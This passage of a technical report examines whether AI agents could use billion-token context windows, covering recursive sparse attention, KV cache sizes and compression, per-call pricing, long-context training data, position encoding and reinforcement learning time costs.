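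The longest test Subquadratic has published is easier than RULER. SubQ 1.1 Small, an earlier model, found one planted code in texts of 12 million tokens in 49 of 50 cases. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) says that the data company Appen verified the results. But a random code stands out from ordinary prose, so almost any reasonable selection method should find it. Ramirez and colleagues also report that 16-bit arithmetic became a practical constraint at around eight million tokens, because some values were too small for the format to represent. Using more precise numbers in a few places would probably fix this, but such problems may well be worse at a billion tokens.

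### Searching a tree

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in full, which makes the method easier to judge at untested lengths. The layer arranges the text as a tree, grouping every 16 consecutive tokens under a parent node, every 16 parents under a node of the next level, and so on. Each node has one key and one value that summarize everything below it. The value is the average of the values of the node's 16 children. The key comes from a small network, the same one at every level, trained so that a node's score for a query predicts how much attention a dense model would give to the tokens under it.

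For a text of a million tokens, the top level has about 3,900 nodes, each covering 256 tokens. The layer scores the query against all of them and keeps the best 256. Each of these has 16 children, which gives 4,096 candidates at the next level, each covering 16 tokens. The layer again keeps the best 256 and reads all 4,096 of their children, which are individual tokens. If a longer text would give the top level more than 4,096 nodes, the layer adds another level above it. Each level therefore needs at most 4,096 comparisons, and a text 16 times as long needs only one more level.

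The summaries of the nodes that the layer doesn't open enter the same softmax as the individual tokens, so the query still gets a rough view of the rest of the text. This helps slightly. A model trained without the summaries had an average RULER score of 70.4 from 131,000 to a million tokens, compared with 72.3 for the model trained with them.

The treatment of positions matters more. A model trained on short texts with rotary position embedding has never processed large distances between tokens. Wang and colleagues ignore the true distances and number the candidates from 0 to 4,095 within each list, with the query at the end, so every distance falls within the range covered in training. A version with ordinary positions, rescaled for long texts by a method called YaRN, scored 1.9 at a million tokens, compared with 60.5 for the full method. The numbering presumably has a drawback for an agent's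 log, since the model can no longer tell from positions alone whether two events were an hour or a month apart, but dates in the text would solve that.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and trained it only on texts of 32,000 tokens. They trained three comparison models on the same data, using dense attention, DeepSeek's method and MoBA. The table shows the average RULER scores. For the comparison models, they remapped positions with DCA, the better of two standard methods at these longer lengths. At each length, the sparse methods read the same number of entries per query.

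| Method | 32,000 | 131,000 | 524,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 94.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 49.3 |
| Dense attention | 94.6 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 95.2 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 22.6 |
| MoBA | 81.8 | 37.9 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| Share of the text read per query | 18% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The tree beat dense attention while attending to only about 1% of the text, but dense attention was at a disadvantage because nobody had trained it at these lengths. The score dropped to 49.3 at two million tokens, which is too low for practical use, though a small model trained on 32,000 tokens can hardly be expected to do much better.

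The method also saves time, though by a smaller factor than it reduces comparisons. At 524,000 tokens on one H200, it read 3.2 times as fast as dense attention (80 seconds against 257) and wrote 3.8 times as fast. More important for very long texts, its time to write one token stayed at about 6.1 milliseconds from 131,000 to 524,000 tokens, while that of dense attention rose from 8.6 to 23.4. At two million tokens, the method took 10.7 milliseconds per token and dense attention took 2.9 seconds, mostly because the dense model's cache no longer fitted on the processor and the model had to copy part of it from slower memory for every token.

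### Six levels for a billion tokens

A five-level tree covers up to 268 million tokens and a six-level tree up to 4.3 billion, so a billion tokens needs six levels. The table shows one query's path down the tree.

| Tokens under each node | Candidates | Nodes kept | Tokens still in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 954 | 256 | 268 million |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 256 | 16.8 million |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 256 | 1 million |
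| 256 | 4,096 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 4,096 | all | 4,096 |

The search reads at most 4,096 entries per level, or 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 in total, while dense attention would read a billion. The top level has only 954 nodes here, so the search actually reads somewhat fewer.

The measured speeds allow a rough estimate of the time needed to read a billion tokens. At 524,000 tokens, the model with three levels took 0.15 milliseconds per token. If six levels took twice as long, a billion tokens would take one H200 about three and a half days. Scaling the dense model's 257 seconds with the square of the length gives about 30 years. These figures are for a model with 4 billion weights, and larger models would take longer, but a provider could split days of work among many processors.

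Sparse selection reduces how much of the cache the model reads for each token, but the layer still has to build and store the whole tree, along with every token's key and value. For Qwen3-4B, the cache for a million tokens takes 137 gibibytes, so a billion tokens would take about 147 terabytes. The upper levels of the tree add less than 7% to that. Wang and colleagues keep the individual tokens in main memory and only the upper levels on the processor, which works well at two million tokens. At a billion, the upper levels alone would take nearly 10 terabytes, about 70 times the memory of an H200.

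### When selection misses

In dense attention, even a token with a tiny weight contributes a little, but in a sparse attention layer, a token the layer didn't select contributes nothing, or at most a small share of an average, however relevant it is. Suppose the payments agent has worked long enough to fill a billion-token window, and the reviewer's remark about late rate revisions takes up 20 tokens. At the tree's top level, that remark shares one key with about a million other tokens, roughly half a working day of test results, code and tickets. If that key isn't among the 256 of 954 that best match the query, the model can't read the remark in that layer.

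Errors also add up as the search goes down the tree. If the layer keeps the right node 99% of the time at each of its five selections, it reaches the token 95% of the time. At 90% per selection, it reaches the token only 59% of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. A full scan scores every token, so it has to select correctly only once. Under any method, the risk of failure is higher when a question depends on several facts.

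However, a model has more than one chance to select the relevant tokens. Different layers and groups of heads make their own selections, and each token the model writes produces new queries. If the model reasons about the refund complaint and writes "exchange rates", the queries from those words may match a remark that the queries from "refund" did not. The process resembles an agent searching its files in several rounds, but it takes place inside the model. Both kinds of search depend on the reasoning first getting close to the right subject.

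The individual RULER tasks suggest where selection has the most trouble. At a million tokens, the tree method scored 100 on two of three tasks with a single planted item and 95.0 on following a chain of variables. On the two hardest tasks that ask for one of many similar items, it scored 25.0 and 6.2. It scored 85.4 on one task that requires counting words across the whole text but only 23.1 on the other, down from 84.8 at 131,000 tokens. Dense attention with the same training did no better on any of these, so some of the failures must come from the short training texts or the small size of the model rather than from selection.

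To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the selected tokens with those that dense attention would have weighted most. At a billion tokens, they could do this for a sample of queries. Comparing one query with a billion keys in all 60 layers takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or one second on an H200 at full speed. Ten thousand queries would take less than three hours if the GPU could read the keys fast enough. This would measure the share of attention weight that the selection captures, much as Lai and colleagues did for MiniMax's blocks. It wouldn't show what a fully dense model would have answered, because the keys come from a model that used sparse attention while reading.

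A convincing test would repeat this measurement at a million, 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens, keeping the number of selected tokens fixed and recording the time per token. The text should be varied and real, such as agent logs, because repeated filler is easy to ignore. Some questions should be worded differently from the answer, and some should require telling many similar passages apart. Wang and colleagues stopped at two million tokens and Subquadratic at 12 million. LongNet's billion-token run doesn't answer the question because LongNet fixes in advance which positions each token attends to, and systems such as Memory Sparse Attention were built for long lengths in other ways.

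If the share of captured attention fell as the text grew, the number of selected tokens would have to rise with length, but the savings could still be large. If the number of tokens that matter grows with the square root of the length, as in the invented example above, and 16,000 tokens per query are enough at 12 million, a billion tokens would need about 146,000 per query. Reading the text would still take some 3,400 times fewer comparisons than dense attention, as long as finding those 146,000 tokens didn't require a scan of all the rest.

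## Whether the memory and the price of each call can be brought down

Sparse attention reduces how much of the KV cache a model reads, but not how much it stores. Ham and colleagues calculate that, at a million tokens, sparse attention cuts the cache data read per token by a factor of 6.6 to 32 in three recent models. The cache for a single request of that length still occupies 78 to 137 gigabytes, so at a billion tokens it would occupy 78 to 137 terabytes. The provider must pay for that memory for as long as the agent works. The price of a billion-token window therefore depends largely on how far engineers can shrink the cache and how cheaply they can store it.

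### A cache of 147 terabytes

Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per vector and a 16-bit number format, according to the configuration file published with its weights. By the formula given earlier, its KV cache takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token, or 147 terabytes for a billion tokens. The model's weights take about 8 gigabytes.

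In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) measured the caches of three older models with about 7 billion weights each and found that their sizes exactly matched the formula's predictions. In practice, a processor needs somewhat more memory than this. When one of these models read 64,000 tokens, its peak memory use, excluding the weights, was 31% above the size of the cache.

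The table compares the 147 terabytes with the memory in the hardware NVIDIA currently sells for running large models. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU (a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models) has a small amount of very fast memory. A rack combines 72 of these GPUs with 36 ordinary processors, called Vera, which have their own larger, slower memory.

| Memory | Capacity | Number needed for 147 TB |
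|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 512 |
| All GPUs in a rack | 20.7 TB | 7.1 |
| One Vera processor | 1.5 TB | 98 |
| All Vera processors in a rack | 54 TB | 2.7 |

Moving the cache also takes time. One GPU can receive about 0.225 terabytes a second over the network, so it would need 11 minutes to load 147 terabytes. A whole rack loading in parallel would need about 9 seconds.

Most of the savings will have to come from smaller caches, because larger GPU memories are unlikely to solve the problem soon. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has the same 288 gigabytes of memory as the previous generation, though it reads them twice as fast (NVIDIA, 2026). Elmeleegy (2026), also for NVIDIA, writes in *More Performance From Every Byte* that memory supply is tightening and prices are rising, and expects this to continue in the near term.

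### Storing less for each token

The simplest way to save memory is to store each number in fewer bits. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), the cache of Qwen3.6-27B takes 65,536 bytes per token at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits. A 4-bit format called NVFP4 stores 16 numbers and the 8-bit scale factor they share in 9 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for the same numbers at 16 bits. In that format, Qwen3-4B's cache for a billion tokens would shrink to 41 terabytes.

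Sharing key-value heads among query heads also shrinks the cache. In the original LLaMA 7B, every query head has its own keys and values, which take 524,288 bytes a token. Mistral 7B shares each key-value head among four query heads, and Qwen2.5-7B shares each among seven, which brings its cache down to 57,344 bytes a token. Kannekanti and colleagues point out that the three models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much sharing heads lowers quality. Cache size also depends on how many tokens the model's vocabulary needs for a text. An average Arabic sentence in their test took 106 tokens in LLaMA and 44 in Qwen2.5. Because LLaMA also stores more per token, it needed 22 times as much cache for the same sentence.

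Models can also keep a full-length cache in fewer layers. Qwen3.6-27B does so in 16 of its 64 layers, so its cache is less than half the size of Qwen3-4B's, although it has nearly seven times as many weights. Google's Gemma 4 31B does so in 10 of its 60 layers, and the other 50 attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. In those 10 layers, a token's key and value are identical except for the quarter of the key's numbers that the position encoding rotates. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) describes a way to store the shared numbers once, which cuts the cache at 32,000 tokens from 2.50 to 1.67 gibibytes.

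Layers that attend only to recent tokens need only a small, fixed cache, but a model made entirely of such layers loses earlier text. Every layer of Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens. Kannekanti and colleagues hid a five-digit key in filler text to test the model. It found the key in all 72 trials where the key was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it was 4,098 or more tokens back.

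Merging neighboring tokens into one entry, as DeepSeek-V4 does with groups of 4 and 128, saves memory in proportion to the size of the group. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) reports that results from small models trained to merge every eight tokens depend on where a token falls within its group. A model reading an agent's log could therefore recall one order number well and another badly, depending on where the group boundaries fall.

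### 890 bytes a token

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines most of these methods and has several layers share one cache. The model has 40 layers but only four full-length caches. The first two layers attend only to recent tokens. The next 18 form three groups of six. The first layer in each group builds a cache with one entry for every two tokens, and the other five reuse it. The last 20 layers share a single cache with one entry per token. The four caches therefore hold 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.

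Each entry has 512 numbers stored at 4 bits, which take 288 bytes with their scale factors, and a shorter search key of 128 numbers, which takes about 68 bytes. The 2.5 entries take 890 bytes in total, the size DeepSeek reports. That is about a quarter of the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1/437 of that for DeepSeek's first model.

| Model | Bytes per token | A billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 524,288 | 524 TB |
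| Qwen3-4B | 147,456 | 147 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 78,000 | 78 TB |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 8 bits | 32,768 | 33 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 | 0.89 TB |

At this rate, the cache for a billion tokens would fit in four Rubin GPUs or in the main memory of one Vera processor, and a single GPU could load it over the network in about four seconds. It would still be more than a thousand times larger than the 375 to 625 megabytes of information that a billion tokens of text contain, so it may be possible to compress it further.

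DeepSeek reports that 4-bit storage reduces the model's accuracy only marginally. V4.1-Flash also outperforms V4-Flash, but it is a much larger model with newer training data, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the smaller cache. The model accepts up to a million tokens, and nobody has shown that 890 bytes per token would be enough to tell apart the many similar passages in a billion tokens.

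### Compressing the text before the model reads it

A smaller model can also shorten the input before the main model reads it. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 600 million weights to turn every 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector. They also trained a version of Qwen3-4B to read these vectors instead of the text. To preserve exact details, they had the system reproduce some of the compressed documents word for word. At 16 tokens per vector, Qwen3-4B would have far less to read, and its cache for a billion tokens would shrink to about 9 terabytes.

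The tests they highlight use inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the results may not hold for very long ones. They also built an agent that skims the compressed text and retrieves the original text of any part that looks relevant. This is still retrieval, but the model has a rough view of everything before it decides what to look up.

Researchers have put much work into deleting cache entries that seem unimportant, but providers have made little use of this approach. Li, McLeish and colleagues explain that many such methods work only after the model has read the whole text, so they save nothing on the reading. Some also delete different entries in different attention heads. Serving programs such as vLLM assume that all heads have caches of the same length, so they have to hide the deleted entries instead of freeing their memory. Training a compact cache for one collection of documents, as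 Epoch AI suggested for know-how, takes about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs for a model with 8 billion weights.

### Keeping the cache out of GPU memory

Most of a long cache could be stored in slower, cheaper memory, because a sparse model reads little of it at a time. With a billion-token window, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would store about 720 gigabytes of keys and values. For each new token, its 38 sparse layers would read 512 entries each, about 5.6 megabytes in all, the same as at a million tokens.

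The model, however, compares every new token with all of the search keys. At a billion tokens, the keys would take up 170 gigabytes, more than half the memory of a Rubin GPU, and reading them once would take that GPU about 9 milliseconds. Sparse selection therefore limits how much of the cache the model reads, but the memory needed to store the cache and the time needed to scan the search keys still grow with the length of the text. Subquadratic says its method avoids the full scan, but a method like that would not reduce the memory needed.

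Providers already move caches out of GPU memory while an agent waits for a tool or a person. DeepSeek keeps the caches of earlier conversations on flash drives for at least 72 hours. It keeps the small caches for recent tokens in main memory for only a few minutes. If they are gone, it approximately rebuilds them from the last 128 tokens. Together with the smaller entries, this cuts V4.1-Flash's long-term storage to an eighth of V4-Flash's.

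In 2026, hardware companies began building storage designed to hold these caches. NVIDIA's CMX is a system of flash drives that a large group of GPUs shares over a fast network, and NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX* reports a capacity of petabytes per group. One petabyte would hold six of Qwen3-4B's billion-token caches, or more than 1,100 at DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token. NVIDIA advertises up to five times as many tokens a second as with traditional storage, but its overview doesn't describe the tests behind that figure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* (2026) reported that partners would deliver the first systems in the second half of the year, and that the cloud provider CoreWeave and the AI company Mistral were among the early adopters.

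### Paying again for text already read

An agent sends its whole history with every call, most of which is unchanged since the last call. With prefix caching, the provider keeps the KV cache of a text it has already processed and reuses it whenever a new request begins with exactly the same text. This works because adding text at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged. In three sets of recorded coding sessions, Ham and colleagues found that 94% to 97% of the tokens in each request were already in the cache.

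Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists prices of $0.10 per million tokens of new input, $0.01 per million of cached input and $0.50 per million of output. A typical job today is cheap at these rates. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 154 calls and 8 million tokens per problem for one coding model. If 95% of those tokens were cached, the input would cost about 12 cents.

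If Savant had a billion-token window at the same rates, the first reading of the text would cost $100. Every later call would cost $10, so a job of 154 calls would cost $1,540, plus a few cents for output. The table applies the same calculation to the prices Subquadratic lists for its competitors, whose windows hold at most a million tokens.

| Model | First reading of a billion tokens | Each later call | 154 later calls |
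|---|---|---|---|
| SubQ Savant | $100 | $10 | $1,540 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $200 | $20 | $3,080 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $500 | $50 | $7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2,000 | $100 | $15,400 |

These figures assume that the price per token stays the same at a billion tokens, which is 250 times Savant's window and 1,000 times the others'. That is most plausible for Savant, because Subquadratic says the model's computation per token doesn't grow with length. A provider whose model scans every earlier token would probably have to charge more per token.

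The first reading would also be slow. Savant takes 11.25 seconds per million tokens to read four million, and at that rate a billion would take a little over three hours. It would take about four and a half hours if the time kept growing slightly faster than the input, as it does between one million and four million tokens. An agent that filled its window gradually over several months would avoid this single long wait unless the provider deleted its cache.

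Changing the cached text is also expensive. If someone deletes a wrong record near the beginning, the model has to process everything after it again, which can cost up to $100. Hiding the record from attention is nearly free, but Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, found that it can remove information the model still needs. In one test, an early record gave a duration of 12 hours and a later one changed it to 18, referring back to the early record for the unit. With the early record hidden, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers, some leaving out the unit and others failing to stop. With only the old number hidden, all eight answered every question correctly. An agent's operator will usually do better to leave the wrong record in place and add a correction at the end.

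### Sharing one cache among many agents

If the payments company put the same billion tokens of code, documents and past decisions at the beginning of every agent's window, and each agent's own work after them, a thousand agents could share one copy of the cache. The company would pay $100 for one first reading instead of $100,000 for a thousand, and the provider would store 147 terabytes for Qwen3-4B instead of 147 petabytes.

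At list prices, however, each agent would still pay $10 a call for the cached text, or $1.54 million for a thousand jobs of 154 calls. Sharing the cache would cut the total bill by only about 6% unless the provider passed on its storage savings. The provider has reason to do so, because the shared cache takes up the same memory however many agents use it, and generating each new token requires reading only a small part of it.

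### When a billion-token agent would pay for itself

The main alternative to a billion-token window is an agent that compacts its history into a summary. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that when cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, compaction saves money once the history is more than ten times as long as the summary. For a billion tokens, any summary shorter than 100 million tokens would meet that condition. At Savant's prices, one call over the full billion tokens to write a 100,000-token summary would cost about $10, and rereading the summary in the 154 calls that use it would add about 16 cents in total. The full window would have to be worth about $1,500 more per job than compaction to justify its price.

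This break-even estimate assumes, for illustration, that having the whole record saves an engineer one hour per job, that this hour costs $100, that the job takes two hours and that a GPU costs $5 an hour. The 154 calls could then cost at most 65 cents each, about a fifteenth of Savant's present price for a billion cached tokens. The same $100 would rent ten GPUs for two hours, with 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. If the whole cache had to stay in GPU memory, it could take up at most about 2,900 bytes a token, even with nothing left for computation or profit.

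Qwen3-4B's cache is 50 times too large for that budget, and renting 512 GPUs for the job would cost $5,120. At 890 bytes a token, the cache would need four GPUs, which would cost $40 and leave some money for other expenses. Storing it on flash drives while the agent waits would cost even less.

The agent also doesn't need the full record in every call. It could do most of its work in a short window and query the billion-token cache only when it found something it couldn't explain, such as the refunds that were a few cents off. Ten such queries per job would cost $100 in total even at today's list price, as long as the provider kept the cache between them. A recursive model that reread the whole record in pieces would cost about $100 per query at the same rates.

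## Whether models can be trained for such lengths

Even if a provider could afford to store a billion tokens, it would still need a model that had learned to use them. Developers can train a model on texts as long as those it will later read, or train it on shorter texts and extend its context window afterwards. They mostly train on shorter texts. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), models read over 95% of their training text in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. DeepSeek-V3 read 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then about 126 billion, under 1% of the total, in longer ones.

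### Where the long text runs out

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained on million-token sequences. Its developers collected 188.5 billion tokens from about 21 million documents and sorted them into nine groups by length, from 4,000 tokens to a million. Several groups at the extremes were empty or nearly empty. The mathematics sources, for example, had two documents in the 128,000-token group and none above it. The developers then trained the model on million-token sequences for 2,000 steps, with about 48 sequences per step, and stopped when further steps no longer lowered the loss.

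The average document in that collection had only about 9,000 tokens, so most of the million-token sequences must have been many documents joined together. Such sequences teach a model very little about using distant text, because the documents are often unrelated. If a tax form follows a recipe, the recipe doesn't help to predict the form. Some developers block attention between the documents in a sequence, so that a token can draw only on its own document.

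More long text exists than the Soofi S collection suggests. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, has 78 billion tokens in documents of at least 131,072 tokens, though its description warns that a long document isn't necessarily coherent. *Latent Sparse Attention* describes a collection of 18.9 billion tokens in 134,740 documents, which average about 140,000 tokens each without any being joined together. It counts a whole code repository or agent session as one document. The collection has no parliamentary records longer than 256,000 tokens and no discussions longer than 512,000. All of it together would make about 19 sequences of a billion tokens, less than half the number of million-token sequences that Soofi S used in a single training step.

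The long documents also have to contain passages that depend on distant text. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) describes models trained to read 128,000 tokens on documents selected by how many of their tokens have such dependencies. Loose selection produced worse models than strict selection, and increasing the training text from 2 to 10 billion tokens didn't make up the difference.

### Making long examples

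Developers can also make long examples themselves. Some join documents that answer the same query or cite one another, and others insert misleading passages between two parts that belong together. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) builds its long documents from machine-written versions of a real document, and reports better predictions on both short and long text. But half of the documents in its long-text test had fewer than about 1,230 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works at a million tokens.

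Agent histories are a more promising source, because they are long and their later events depend on earlier ones. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns such histories into three kinds of question. The first requires finding a specific passage among several on the same topic, and the second requires facts from different points in the history. The third requires tracking changes over time, for instance to work out what a file contained just before its third edit. A program can compute the answer by replaying the recorded edits from a complete early copy of the file. The text given to the model stops before the agent next reads that file, so the model can't copy the answer.

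Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 40 billion tokens, in sequences of 256,000 tokens each. Ten billion came from agent histories and the rest from ordinary text such as books and code. All versions then had the same fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example tasks. The table gives their scores on three tests of long inputs and two of software engineering.

| Training on long sequences | CorpusQA | GraphWalks | Oolong-Synth | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
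|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.1 | 53.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Raw histories | 61.8 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 35.9 |
| Raw histories, learning only from the agent's own words | 61.0 | 31.3 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 33.9 |
| Histories turned into questions | 63.8 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 36.4 |

Raw histories, without the questions, brought 11.5 of the 12.3 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, though some of that may be due to the 30 billion tokens of ordinary text, which the version in the first row also lacked. The questions helped more on CorpusQA, adding two points to the six from raw histories. These differences are modest, and they were measured at 256,000 tokens, about a four-thousandth of a billion. Still, the method needs no human authors and should work on longer records. The payments agent's six months of logs, for example, would yield questions whose answers lie months back.

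### Distances that training never covered

The alternative is to train on short texts and extend the model. Here the first obstacle is RoPE, which takes the entries of each query and key in pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. For two tokens that are t positions apart, the angles of pair i differ by

$$t \cdot B^{-2i/d}$$

where d is the number of entries and B is a constant, originally 10,000. The first pair (i = 0) turns by one radian per token and has gone through every angle many times in even a short text. The last pair turns by about one radian per 10,000 tokens. In a text of 8,000 tokens it never gets past 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees. At a distance of 100,000 tokens, it has turned more than one and a half times, and the model has learned nothing about what such angles mean. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a version of their tree method that used ordinary positions.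 Trained on texts of 32,000 tokens, it scored 95.2 on RULER at that length and 1.0 at 131,000.

To make a window four times as long, YaRN, the usual remedy, turns the slow pairs about four times more slowly, so that the angles at 131,000 tokens are roughly those the model was trained on at 32,000. This raised the score at 131,000 tokens from 1.0 to 66.2. But stretching also makes nearby tokens harder to tell apart. Stretching from 32,000 tokens to a billion, a factor of about 30,000, would leave two tokens 30,000 positions apart with about the same difference in angle in the slow pairs as adjacent tokens had before. The method stopped working long before a billion tokens. A dense version of the same model with YaRN scored 80.0 at 131,000 tokens, 48.3 at 262,000 and 3.6 at 524,000.

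DCA cuts the text into chunks and renumbers the positions so that no distance exceeds those in training. It was slightly worse than YaRN at 131,000 tokens and far better at 524,000. However, tokens in different distant chunks can end up at the same apparent distance, so the model loses information about their order. Developers can also restart the numbering in every document, which suits a library better than one continuous log, or number only the entries a sparse layer selects, as the tree method does. Keeping distances within the trained range isn't enough, since DeepSeek's sparse attention with DCA did so and the tree method still clearly beat it at a million tokens.

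### Trained on thousands of tokens, tested on millions

The longest extrapolations come from a line of work called hierarchical sparse attention. Like MoBA, it reads only the chunks of text that best match each new token, but it scores each 64-token chunk by a learned summary instead of an average. The weight of any one token is then

$$\text{its share within its chunk} \times \text{its chunk's share among the chosen chunks}$$

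Because the chunk's score is part of the result, ordinary training can improve the summaries directly, whereas MiniMax had to train its scorer to imitate the main attention. The distant part of the attention also uses only rotations covered in training.

Leng, Hu and colleagues tested a small model of this kind at 32 million tokens (*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, 2025). Hu, Zhou and colleagues trained a larger one, HSA-UltraLong, on more than 8 trillion tokens and tested it at 16 million tokens (*Every Token Counts*, 2025). Hu, Wei and colleagues introduced an improved design, HiLS, in July 2026 (*Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*). The scores below are for RULER-style tasks.

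| Model | Training length | Test length | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng's model, 240 million weights | 4,000 | 32 million | 8,000 | 82 (one needle), 69 (several), 89 (variable chains) |
| HSA-UltraLong, 8 billion weights | 16,000, then 32,000 | 16 million | 500 | Over 90 on most retrieval tasks |
| HiLS, 345 million weights | 8,000 | 4 million | 500 | 96 (one needle), 89 (several), 43 (variable chains) |
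| HiLS, 7 billion weights | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 | 94.7 on average |

The dense counterpart of the 7-billion-weight model scored 99.7 at 8,000 tokens, 33.0 at 16,000 and zero at 128,000 under the same conditions, except that it did not use YaRN. Extending a model from a million tokens to a billion is a 1,000-fold increase, which is within the range covered by the table.

However, these models had been trained on tasks like those in the test. Hu, Zhou and colleagues turned 1% of their training samples into needle tasks, HiLS's developers did the same with 5% of the small model's, and Leng's models were fine-tuned on RULER itself. The version of the small HiLS model that kept the original rotation speeds was then trained on 10 billion tokens of long text at a length of 256,000 tokens. Its scores at a million tokens fell from 97 to 64 with several needles and from 53 to 22 on variable chains,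 which may be because the new text contained no needles. On LongBench, a test with realistic documents, the larger HiLS model beat dense attention with YaRN by only 33.2 to 31.7.

Leng and colleagues also examined why their model failed. At eight million tokens, nearly all versions of it still had the right chunk among the eight they selected, but the weaker ones ranked it too low or failed to use its contents. Doubling the length of the training texts to 8,000 tokens raised the average score at a million tokens from 85.8 to 89.5 but lowered it at 32 million from 79.8 to 61.7.

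Training on shorter windows is still partly limited by the shortage of good long text. HSA-UltraLong first trained in windows of 16,000 tokens, and its accuracy declined as tests got longer, because most documents in those windows were much shorter. It improved markedly after training on 175 billion tokens of texts that were each actually 32,000 tokens long, which are far easier to find than million-token documents. Hu, Zhou and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning on short examples can undo some of the gain.

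### Reinforcement learning in real time

The points above concern reading, but an agent also has to learn to act over a long period. Developers mostly teach this with reinforcement learning, in which attempts take real time. At 100 tokens a second, a model needs 116 days to write a billion tokens. If it writes only a tenth of them and the rest are files and test results, it needs about 12 days, plus the time the tools take to run.

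Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, since each update to the weights depends on the results of the last attempts. A thousand rounds would take about four months with three-hour attempts, but more than three centuries with 116-day attempts. Even ten rounds of 116-day attempts would take over three years. Researchers also need to see how one training run turned out before they can design the next. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, says experiments get much harder to iterate on when a model takes three hours to respond. He accepts that some can run side by side, but calls the delay "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning slow progress in AI.

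Running more attempts in parallel helps when success is rare, but it doesn't shorten a round. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 63% with a hundred attempts and 95% with three hundred.

Rewards along the way give the model feedback sooner. Rewarding the payments agent for each of its 1,000 reviewed changes would give it one reward for every 270,000 tokens instead of one at the end. Developers could also string separate tasks together, each with its own reward. But a reward for passing a review doesn't credit the agent for noticing a remark in the second month that matters only in the sixth, unless the training carries later rewards back that far.

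The most practical approach is probably to save the record of a long job and start many short attempts from its end, so that each attempt takes an hour instead of months. The questions in *TrajLong* are a simple case of this. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) similarly rewards a model for reconstructing long documents, including books, papers and code, and a program can check the result. Training on the longest documents helped most, and short ones did not improve a model that already had a million-token window.

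Training on frozen histories has two drawbacks. First, the KV cache depends on the weights, so every update makes the saved cache out of date. SubQ Savant would need about three hours to reread a billion tokens, so rereading them after each of a thousand updates would take about four months, although a developer could spread the work over more processors. Second, the agent learns only to use a history that an earlier model produced. It gets no practice at producing a good one, for example by running an experiment in March because the answer will be useful in June.

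### A demonstration at 100 million tokens

Since a billion-token demonstration is so far off, a sensible intermediate goal is 100 million tokens, 25 times the longest window on sale. The developers would have to publish the lengths they trained on and how much of that text contained real links between passages more than a million tokens apart. They should test the model on kinds of tasks it was not trained on, which rules out needle-in-a-haystack tests if the training included them.

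The text should be one continuous record, such as a large code repository with its full history or an agent's log. Replaying the edits would supply questions with known answers. Some questions should depend on the order of two events tens of millions of tokens apart, because several of the position fixes weaken that information. The model should also do as well on short tasks as it did before its window grew.

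A model with a billion-token window would then have to beat cheaper methods on the same questions, including search, compaction and models that call themselves on pieces of the text. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small open model to call itself on pieces of a document, using windows of only 8,000 tokens. On a synthetic version of OOLONG, it matched GPT-5.4 with a million-token window on documents longer than 40,000 tokens.

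The reading itself would be affordable. At Savant's prices, a thousand questions about the same 100 million tokens would cost roughly $1,000.

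## What systems built for 100 million tokens or more have shown

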